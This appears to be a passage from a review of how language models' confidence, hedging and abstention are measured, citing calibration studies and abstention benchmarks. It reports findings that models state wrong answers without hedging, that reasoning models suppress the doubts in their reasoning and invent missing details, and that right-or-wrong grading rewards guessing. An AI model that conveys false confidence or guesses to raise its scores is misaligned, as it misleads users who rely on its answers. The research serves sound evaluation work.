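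Confidence scores can have a spread-out histogram and still have little relation to accuracy. This was true of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose scores fell in two separate parts of the scale, around 25% and from 80% to 100%. Checking whether scores are related to accuracy requires a set of graded answers and both AUROC and ECE, because the two metrics can disagree, as they do in two results from Wang and Zhang. With a single scored answer, GPT-5-mini had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.68 on the conversational questions. Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA had a much worse ECE of 0.64 but a higher AUROC of 0.73. Someone choosing by ECE alone would pick GPT-5-mini's scores, even though they were worse at finding errors.

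Scores like those of Qwen3-4B are the ones worth recalibrating, by replacing each score with the accuracy observed at that score. This requires a reasonably large sample of graded answers. If 50 answers have the same score and 70% of them are right, the standard error on that 70% is about 6 points. The sample also has to be separate from the answers used to judge the result, or the correction will look better than it is.

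The correction only holds for the kind of question in the sample. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, cites earlier evidence that models' self-assessment gets worse when the questions change, and Wang and Zhang's figures suggest how much. On the conversational questions, Qwen3-4B was 82% accurate and its single-answer scores had an ECE of 0.16. If that error was all overconfidence, subtracting 16 points from every score would roughly fix the average. On HotpotQA, the same model was 26% accurate with an ECE of 0.64, so the same correction would leave its scores about 48 points too high on average.

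The correction can even make calibration worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on spatial puzzles and on words from books, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions, so lowering all its scores would make it more underconfident on those. A system that handles several kinds of question needs a graded sample of each, and a new sample whenever users start asking a different kind.

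## Turning hedging words into confidence levels

Hedging words can convey a model's uncertainty only if the model uses them, and models often fail to do so. Comparing these words with the model's accuracy also requires assigning them numbers, and there is no agreed method for this.

### How often models hedge unprompted

In 2023, chatbots almost never hedged. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families 284 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When the prompt contained only the question, no more than 5% of the answers included any expression of certainty or uncertainty.

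Asking for an expression of certainty raised that to 65%, but the extra markers were often the wrong ones. Across all prompts that added something to the bare question, 20% of answers included a phrase that made them sound more confident, such as "I'm certain", and 14% included one that made them sound less confident. The phrases did separate better answers from worse ones, since answers with a weakening phrase were wrong 68% of the time, but even the confident answers were wrong 47% of the time on average.

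*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures, from 142 factual questions put to five open-weight models at the end of May 2026. The models hedged 22.3% of their wrong answers and 8.2% of their right ones, or about 14% of all answers. The models, questions and coding rules all differed from those used in 2023, so the apparent progress since then is uncertain. The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers, which probably discouraged hedging. The raters also put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements, so the true rate of hedging was somewhat higher.

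Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a key detail removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and guessed otherwise. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the models did not hedge their wrong answers significantly more often (27.3%, compared with 22.3% for complete questions). Only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the missing context or what the model had assumed. Across both versions of the questions, the wording of an answer predicted whether it was right with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

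*MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on the physics and operation of MRI scanners, reports an even weaker result. In 5,460 free-text answers from four models, hedging identified errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 for every model.

There is also some qualitative evidence from public chatbots. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Where rules differ between the four nations of the UK, several chatbots gave the rule for one nation as if it applied everywhere. A missing caveat isn't quite the same as a missing hedge, because the model may have been confident in the rule it gave, but either way the reader gets an unqualified answer.

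### The bias against hedges in preference data

Chatbots may make plain statements partly because of how developers train them from base models. In a common method, people choose between pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues found that the base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 wrote more weakening phrases than strengthening ones, while the versions trained on human feedback did the opposite.

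The researchers then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project with questions about capital cities. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with strengthening phrases and −1.86 for those with weakening phrases. Training a chatbot on these scores would reward it for dropping its hedges.

The human choices used to train the reward model show a much smaller bias. Weakening phrases appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengthening phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so the annotators preferred text with neither kind of phrase to confident language, and liked weakening phrases least. It isn't clear how such small differences led to such a large penalty. The reward model may have exaggerated the pattern, or it may have given the test replies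 low scores because they were openers such as "I think it's" rather than natural answers.

### Human ratings of a phrase

When a model writes "It probably opened in 1890", a tester can put a number on "probably" by asking people how they read it, by asking another model, by counting how often the model's answers with "probably" are right, or by measuring the model's average internal confidence when it writes the word. The first two methods estimate how likely a reader would think the claim is. That may be quite different from the model's accuracy or internal confidence when it uses the word, which the other two methods measure.

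Human ratings are the oldest method, and they show that people disagree about what hedging words mean. This was a practical problem long before language models. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they'd had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In the 1980s the psychologist Thomas Wallsten and colleagues had people judge how well different probabilities fitted a phrase. Most phrases fitted a wide range of probabilities, and the range differed from person to person.

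Defining hedging words numerically doesn't fully prevent readers from misinterpreting them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, but David Budescu and colleagues found that readers of its statements typically took the phrase to mean a much lower probability, even when they could look up the definition. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought readers' interpretations closer to the definition.

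Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled ratings from publications from 1967 to 2022 into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. "Very likely" gets 0.853, "likely" 0.655, "possible" 0.464 and "unlikely" 0.198. When an answer contains several such phrases, the researchers average their values, because research by Budescu and Wallsten suggests that listeners roughly average them too.

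A single figure for each phrase leaves out how much raters disagreed. For "likely", the middle half of raters in one of the older studies gave values from 0.55 to 0.85. The figures also pool different kinds of data. Some studies asked for probabilities, one reported ranges, and another used a seven-point confidence scale, which Duan and colleagues stretched to run from 0 to 1. The studies also had different raters and different lists of phrases. These differences probably explain some orderings that few readers would choose, with "absolutely certain" (0.92) below "certain" (0.962) and "quite probable" below "probable".

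Terranova and colleagues collected ranges instead of single values. They asked ten native speakers of each of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that each of 80 hedged answers might express. The ranges averaged 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. They then fitted a probability curve to each expression so that as much of the curve as possible fell inside the raters' ranges. A wide curve means that people find the phrase vague or disagree about it.

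The readings also varied by language. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the weakest expressions higher than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers rated the strongest ones lower. Some of this variation may come from the phrases rather than the readers, because GPT-5 mini wrote them and, for most of the languages, no native speaker checked them before the rating began. The attention checks excluded anyone who put the bottom of the range for a very confident expression below 40%, or the top of the range for a very doubtful one above 60%. This removes careless raters, but it would also remove people who sincerely read the words differently, so it may have made people look more alike than they are.

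Models can produce more hedging phrases than anyone can rate, so a rating table needs a way to handle new ones. Tao and colleagues trained a small model for this, and Terranova and colleagues compared three methods. The simplest method worked best, with an average error of 0.075. It finds the rated expressions most similar to the new one and averages their values. A fine-tuned text encoder (0.152) and a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters (0.183) had larger errors, probably because there were only 560 rated expressions to learn from.

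Human ratings are the right choice for studying what users will believe, but they predict errors less dependably because the procedure doesn't check how the model uses the words. Duan and colleagues tested their table on eight combinations of model and dataset, and it did better than chance in seven. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the AUROC was 0.41 and the answers that would sound more doubtful to a person were right more often.

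Their table also has no value for unhedged answers, although models write these most of the time. Testers commonly count them as 100%, but no rater assigned that value.

### A model as judge

The second method is to show another model the whole answer and have it rate how confident the answer sounds. In their 2024 paper on faithfulness, Yona and colleagues used Gemini Ultra as the judge. They gave it a few worked examples and prompted it to identify the claim in each answer and score how decisively the answer stated it. To check the scores, they rewrote 100 answers to include phrases such as "highly likely" and compared the judge's average score for each phrase with a public survey of how people interpret them. The averages generally agreed with the survey.

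A judge model can handle wordings that no table lists and phrases that modify each other, as in "I'm fairly sure, though I may be mixing it up with another bridge". Its main weakness is that facts learned in training may affect its scores. If its training data gave 1890 as the year the Forth Bridge opened, it may score "probably 1890" higher than "probably 1887", although the hedge is the same. Duan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model's prior beliefs affect the numbers it assigns to hedges.

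*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tries to keep the judge models' knowledge of the subject from affecting their scores. Its prompt tells them to ignore that knowledge and score only the linguistic cues, from 0 to 100, with human-rated phrases for reference. The paper also averages scores over several models to reduce the effect of any one judge's habits. An easy test for leakage is to put the same hedge on a true answer and a false one and see whether the score changes.

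#### Faithfulness in 2024

Yona and colleagues used the decisiveness scores to measure faithfulness, the match between a model's wording and its internal confidence. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things, and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The faithfulness scores below give each level of internal confidence equal weight, so a model that never hedges gets 0.5.

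| Prompt | Range over five models and two datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard question | 0.52–0.57 |
| Be less specific if unsure of the details | 0.51–0.54 |
| Hedge if uncertain | 0.51–0.70 |
| Hedge if uncertain, with examples | 0.52–0.63 |

Under the standard prompt, the models didn't hedge, even on questions where their resampled answers often contradicted each other. Asking for hedges helped a little, but the top score of 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on PopQA, was an outlier. The same model with the same prompt scored 0.59 on Natural Questions, and adding worked examples lowered its PopQA score to 0.53.

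Even a score of 0.70 is below the 0.75 that a model would get by hedging every answer to a decisiveness of 0.5. Plots of the best cases show only a weak correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence, so the models hedged some answers they gave consistently and flatly stated others that they would contradict on another try.

These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. For testers, the main finding is that models reliably hedge when told to, but not necessarily in the right places.

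### The accuracy observed with each phrase

A tester with graded answers can assign a confidence level to a hedging phrase by counting how often answers that use it are right, regardless of what the phrase means to people. If GPT-4o writes "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 of them are right, the phrase corresponds to 80% confidence for GPT-4o on that kind of question. This works even if a model uses "perhaps" for things it nearly always gets right, as long as it does so consistently.

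Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether models are that consistent. They prompted seven models to hedge on seven datasets, including school maths, medical exams and case law, and measured how often answers with each hedging phrase were correct on one part of a dataset. They then used those accuracies as confidence scores, either on the rest of the same dataset or on a different one. As a baseline, they asked the same models for numeric scores. The figures below are expected calibration errors (ECE), in percentage points.

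| Model | Phrases, same dataset | Phrases, different dataset | Written numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.7 | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.8 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| Average of all seven | 8.2 | 17.7 | 16.6 |

Within a dataset, the phrases had a lower error than the numbers for every model except GPT-4o, but on a different dataset they had a higher error for every model except Llama.

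The within-dataset result is weaker evidence for hedging words than it seems. Liu and colleagues used graded answers to set the value of each phrase but took the numbers exactly as the models wrote them. Correcting the numbers with the same graded answers would have been fairer and would surely have reduced their error too. A low ECE also doesn't show that the phrases help anyone find the wrong answers, since giving every phrase the model's average accuracy would also produce a low ECE.

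The values of the phrases rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on each dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. The value of "probably" therefore seems to have largely reflected how hard the dataset was. The order of the phrases also varied between datasets. On a scale where 1 means the same order on every pair of datasets and 0 means no relationship, the average was 0.21.

Small samples could cause some of that instability, because the main analysis included phrases with as few as ten uses. With ten answers and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. When the researchers kept only phrases with at least 100 uses, the standard error fell below 5 points, but the average agreement in order was still 0.21, so lack of data isn't the main problem.

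#### Fitted values and the "very likely" gap

Duan and colleagues' method, VOCAL, is a more elaborate version of the same idea. It searches for the phrase values that best predict which answers are right. When an answer contains several phrases, VOCAL averages their values, as with the human table. It also pulls the values of similar phrases towards each other, so that a rare phrase's value is partly based on those of common ones. By default, it measures similarity by how many short fragments two phrases share. If these fragments are runs of letters, "likely" and "unlikely" count as similar despite their opposite meanings, although the pull is weak.

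The fitted values raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.41 to around 0.6 on the maths problems where the human table did worse than chance, but the method needs a fair amount of data. In one test, the AUROC was about 0.52 with 100 training examples, hardly better than guessing, and 0.60 with 500.

The paper takes its title from a comparison of the two sets of values. These are some of the phrases that GPT-4o used on SciQ, a set of science exam questions:

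| Phrase | Human rating | Fitted value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The fitted value of about 36% for "very likely" is the one that best separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones on one dataset, using a prompt that included a list of phrases to use. It isn't GPT-4o's own definition, because nobody prompted GPT-4o to define the phrase.

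The values don't look like accuracies either. A value of zero for "likely" would mean GPT-4o was never right when it used the word, which is hard to believe on exam questions. "Confident", "positive" and "sure" all have the same value, and all eleven values in the published comparison are multiples of 1/31 to three decimal places, which suggests that they were rounded or rescaled. It is safer to read the table as a ranking, in which "I think" goes with better answers than "very likely" does. Even so, this differs strikingly from how people read the two phrases.

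Values fitted to one model partly carry over to another. When the researchers trained VOCAL on one model's SciQ answers and tested it on another's, the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.72. Models seem to share some hedging habits that people miss when they rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

### The average internal confidence behind each phrase

Accuracy may be too strict a test of whether a model uses hedging words consistently, because it also depends on the questions. A model could write "probably" whenever its internal confidence is about 0.7 and still be right 90% of the time on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. In May 2026, Gabrielle Liu and Arman Cohan tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, adapting the 2025 paper's design and replacing accuracy with internal confidence.

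The researchers ran 13 models on 11 datasets, instructing them to answer briefly and to use at most one hedging marker per sentence when uncertain. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, identified the markers. The researchers estimated the answering model's internal confidence in each sentence by repeated sampling, then averaged the estimates over all the sentences containing a given marker to get that marker's value. They also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker, so plain statements have a value too.

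Liu and Cohan tested each value by comparing it with the model's internal confidence in new sentences that contained the same marker. The table gives the average gap, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how much a model's marker values vary within a dataset, as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Model | Gap, same dataset | Gap, different dataset | Spread between markers |
|---|---|---|---|
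| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Within a dataset, the value assigned to a hedging word was fairly close to the model's internal confidence in sentences using that word. On a different dataset, the gap between the two grew for every model and more than doubled for GPT-5. If "probably" has a value of 0.8 for GPT-5 on one task, the model's internal confidence in a "probably" sentence on another task will typically be about 26 percentage points away from that.

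The last column shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro's markers all had similar values, which may explain why it seems to do much better. The similar values left little room for error when the dataset changed, but they also made the markers of little use for telling its answers apart.

#### Ranking without the unhedged answers

Even if markers' confidence values are unreliable, a tester might still be able to use their order, since AUROC depends only on order. At first sight, the order looks much more stable than the values. For most models, the correlation between markers' ranks on one dataset and their ranks on another was at least 0.68, and for Qwen3-32B it was 0.88.

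But these figures include plain statements, which help make the ranking look consistent across datasets. If a model uses "probably", "I think" and "might", and their order is reversed from one dataset to the next, the correlation for the hedges alone is −1. Adding plain statements that rank first in both datasets raises it to 0.2, although the hedges are no more consistent.

When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged answers, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.79 to 0.47 for Qwen3-4B, and from 0.46 to 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the five models in the main comparison, only Qwen3-1.7B kept its ranking, with a correlation of 0.78. Whether a model hedges therefore seems to mean much the same thing on different tasks, but its choice of hedge often doesn't.

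The models' hedges weren't random, though. Within a dataset, the markers' values tended to form a few clusters, more clearly in the larger models. This suggests that a model may have only two or three usable levels of doubt, even if it has twenty ways of phrasing them. Markers with lower values also tended to appear with wrong answers.

The prompt also affects the spread between markers. Liu and Cohan told four of the models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty, an instruction known to make hedges, as people interpret them, better match internal confidence. The spread shrank in all four, from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8B. A prompt that improves hedges for human readers can therefore make the phrases harder to tell apart by how the model itself uses them.

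### What this means for a fixed table

A table that gives "probably" 70% and "might" 40% for every model and every task is convenient, and it is defensible as a record of how people read the words. Using it to judge whether an answer is right requires the values to be stable, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Liu and Cohan found that stability. Building the table from a model's own answers doesn't solve the problem, because the values still change with the task.

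Even a table with just two rows can fail. From the figures that Sadi and colleagues report, it is possible to work out how often hedged and unhedged answers were right for each version of their questions:

| Answer | Complete question | Key detail missing |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 65% right | 51% right |
| Hedge | 36% right | 36% right |

Although the models and the correct answers were the same, unhedged answers were about 13 points less accurate on incomplete questions than on complete ones. The accuracy of hedged answers didn't change. Confidence levels measured on the complete questions would therefore have been too high on the incomplete ones only for plain statements, which make up most of the answers.

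A table that converts hedging words into confidence levels has to be specific to one model, one prompt and one kind of question, and it should have few rows. If a model hedges 14% of its answers, 1,000 graded answers will contain about 140 hedges. Spread evenly over a dozen phrases, that is about 12 each, and the standard error on each phrase's accuracy would be around 13 points. Grouping the hedges into 70 mild and 70 strong ones would reduce the standard error to about 6 points for each group. This would probably lose little information, because models distinguish poorly between individual phrases.

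A tester can get more hedges by asking for them, as all the studies of phrase values did, but then the table applies only to answers written under that prompt. Unprompted hedges may have different values, and those are the hedges most users see.

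## Measuring when a model says it does not know

To score an abstention, researchers must decide whether the model should have abstained, though they don't have to convert a word into a number as they do with hedges. If a user asks "When did the bridge open?" without saying which bridge, every model should decline to answer or ask for the name. The best reply to "When did the Forth Bridge open?" depends on the model, because some models know the answer and others don't. Researchers use separate benchmarks for unanswerable questions and for answerable ones that the model may not know, and results on one type can't be used as a substitute for results on the other.

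### Questions nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some ask about things nobody has established, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out a necessary detail, are unclear about what the user wants, or concern something that may have changed since the model's training. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

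The datasets also contain answerable questions, which catch a model that declines everything. For three maths and science sets, the researchers kept the original questions and added copies with all the background deleted. They then calculated two measures:

abstention recall = unanswerable questions the model declined ÷ all unanswerable questions

abstention precision = unanswerable questions the model declined ÷ all questions it declined

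A model that always abstains has perfect recall, but its precision is only the share of test questions that are unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because most models had high precision.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions about known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set. The Llama models' average recall was almost the same at 8 billion parameters as at 405 billion, and Qwen 2.5 32B, a fairly small open model, did about as well as GPT-4o. All of these models are now old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. Some of the labels are debatable. For instance, a question counts as unanswerable if its answer changed after the models' training data ended, although nothing in the question reveals that.

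The best-known finding comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, abstained 24% less on average and did worse even on maths and science, the subjects their training had emphasised. They often invented details that the question left out. When the researchers let one of them, s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention recall stayed the same or fell.

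The models' reasoning often contained doubts that the final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally register that a problem can't be solved but still don't abstain. Grading the reasoning along with the answer doesn't fix this, because models such as s1.1 also express doubt about problems they can solve, which lowers precision. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall with little loss of precision.

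Two models are a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning in general, and changing the reasoning effort of a third, OpenAI's o1, gave mixed results. Anyone choosing a current reasoning model should test it on unanswerable questions rather than assume it will do worse.

### Questions the model may not know

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years a particular Mexican politician was vice president. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran two OpenAI models on these questions without instructions about guessing. The first three rows below are their results, and the rest are calculated from them.

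| Rate | Calculation | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstention rate | not attempted ÷ all questions | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | correct ÷ (correct + wrong) | 43% | 21% |
| Hallucination rate, as in AA-Omniscience | wrong ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 25% | 97% |
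| Net score | 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions | −4.8 | −56.2 |

The o4-mini model has higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini does better on every rate that takes errors into account. Both models have negative net scores, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat them both.

"Hallucination rate" is defined in different ways. Kalai and colleagues use it for the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is 77% for o4-mini. The AA-Omniscience benchmark leaves correct answers out of the denominator, which raises o4-mini's rate to 97%.

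#### Current models on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* began in November 2025 with 6,000 questions in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. A language-model agent wrote them from academic and industry sources. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results for current models.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its Max setting, has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, the model gets about 12% of the questions wrong and declines or only partly answers about 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, would then be about 57%.

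Gemini 4 Carbon, at its Medium setting, has one of the two lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, so it gets at most 4% of all questions wrong. Its net score is no higher than 64, because versions of Claude Fable 5.2 have the three best scores. Given these two figures, its accuracy is at most about 66%, and it declines or partly answers at least a third of the questions.

Which model is preferable depends on how harmful errors are. Excluding partial answers, about 87% of Fable's answers are right. With a penalty of three points per error, it would score 79 − 36 = 43 per hundred questions. With a penalty of nine, it would score 79 − 108 = −29, worse than a program that always abstains. The benchmark's results include no such penalties, so these scores reflect only Fable's present behaviour.

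The hallucination rate is easy to misread on its own. LFM3-1.7B ranks third, with a rate of 8%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Partial answers also lower the rate because they count in the denominator but not as errors.

Progress has been fast. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored slightly above zero. An earlier 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, which used the original questions, had a top accuracy of 57% and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%. The current accuracy of 79% is on a harder set of questions, so accuracy has probably improved by more than the 22-point difference.

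### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so answering raises the expected score at any confidence above zero. A blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because some answer always has a nonzero chance of being correct.

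Telling models never to abstain can change which one scores higher on accuracy, even though neither has learned anything. When Kalai and colleagues added this instruction, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, overtaking o4-mini's, which hardly changed, at 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's error rate also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%.

The researchers reviewed ten evaluations from four prominent leaderboards to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. The evaluations covered knowledge exams, competition maths, software engineering and following instructions. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 out of 10 because it fails to help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

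The ten evaluations are the ones that get the most attention, not a random sample. The organisers of one leaderboard also maintain a larger collection, which includes a test of social bias where "I don't know" is often the right answer. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but this doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

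Kalai and colleagues also argue that this grading helps keep hallucinations common, because developers choose models and training methods by their scores. That is plausible, but the paper supports it with an argument about incentives and doesn't train any models to test it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concludes that adding a few separate tests of uncertainty isn't enough, and that the main leaderboards have to change.

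### Stating the rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues build on the idea, introduced earlier, of stating the threshold in the instructions. They add the scoring rule to each question, which they call an open rubric. At a correctness threshold of t = 0.75, for example, they tell the model to abstain if its chance of being correct is below 75%, and that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. This is equivalent to a penalty of L = 3.

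A February 2026 study tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four frontier models of the time. In the scores below, a correct answer counts as 1, an abstention as 0 and an error as −L. The figures for thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 are as quoted in a follow-up study, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026).

| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | t = 0 (L = 0) | t = 0.5 (L = 1) | t = 0.75 (L = 3) | t = 0.9 (L = 9) |
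|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

All four models abstained more at higher thresholds, and with a penalty of one point they all scored better when the prompt stated the penalty. But they still abstained far too rarely. All four had negative scores at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, which means that their accuracy on the questions they answered was below the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro scored −1.50 with a penalty of nine points, so it must have answered at least 17% of all the questions wrong, despite the instruction to abstain unless it was 90% sure.

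Kalai and colleagues also used the experiment to show how the choice of score affects whether a developer would adopt a method for reducing errors. In their method, the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Without a stated rule, this reduced accuracy for every model, by between 3 and 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated rule, the method improved the score at every threshold. At t = 0, where abstaining can't help, the model instead chose the better of its two answers, so the gain came from having a second attempt.

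Questions that state a confidence threshold are less natural than ordinary ones, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because users rarely mention a threshold. They are most useful for testing whether a model can adjust its caution when an operator asks it to.

### Abstaining without following the threshold

Moon examined that ability more closely in November 2026, using 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They came from three training stages of four model families (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). The models answered 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA under the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues had used. In half the runs, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

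| Models | Extra line | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | no | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of the 12 | yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | no | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | yes | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At t = 0.75, the line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. This increase alone does not establish that the models were applying a strict threshold, because raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The line also had a large effect when the prompt contained no scoring rule.

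The abstention rate had little room to rise, since 93% of questions were already declined at t = 0.5, but that can't be the whole explanation because the rate didn't rise without the line either. Phi-4 and three other models outside the main group had abstention rates between 38% and 66%, which left plenty of room, but their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

A flat rate could still be consistent with the rule if a model gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. The final version of OLMo 3 7B would have had to do this for about 483 of the 500 questions. Its answers to those questions were right 32% of the time, so such estimates would not be absurd, but they would be too low for many individual answers. An abstention rate alone therefore can't show whether a model is applying the threshold.

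#### More direct tests of the threshold

A model that follows the rule may answer a question at t = 0.5 and decline the same question at 0.9, but it should never do the reverse. Without the extra line, the 12 checkpoints made such inconsistent decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions across five thresholds, and one made them on 40.1%. The inconsistency might come from noise, or the stated threshold might change how confident the model is. Either would be a problem for someone who wants to control the model with a threshold.

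Moon also showed each model its own answer with a stated chance of being correct, such as 70%, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model following the rule would give that answer at t = 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a measure of this switch where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but its abstention rate on real questions still rose by only 3.4 points between the two thresholds. Evidently, a model that can compare two numbers in a prompt won't necessarily compare its own uncertainty with a threshold.

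The wording of the rule affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, stating the rule as penalty points led to 24% abstention, and two paraphrases led to 35% and 10%. Asking the model to reply "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer, without giving a threshold, led to 55%.

More abstention does not necessarily mean better choices. At t = 0.75 without the extra line, OLMo 3 7B abstained on 70% of questions and scored −0.23, while OLMo 2 32B abstained on 36% and scored +0.33. The larger model could answer more questions correctly, so it needed to abstain less often.

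These findings may not extend to frontier models. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, and in three of Moon's model families the larger model responded more to the stated probability. But earlier tests of stated penalties, including one by Wang and colleagues, also found that abstention changed much less than the rule requires.

### What graders count as an abstention

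All these rates depend on how replies are classified, which differs between benchmarks. In AbstentionBench, a reply that adds a caveat or answers only part of the question can count as an abstention. Artificial Analysis counts partial answers separately. SimpleQA's grader has only three categories and must judge whether a reply's content amounts to an attempt.

Kirichenko and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge and found that it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. A 12% error rate could change the ranking of models with similar recall. Because the definition of abstention is broad, high recall can also reflect careful caveats as well as plain refusals to answer. Someone building a system that passes declined questions to a person would want to count the two separately.

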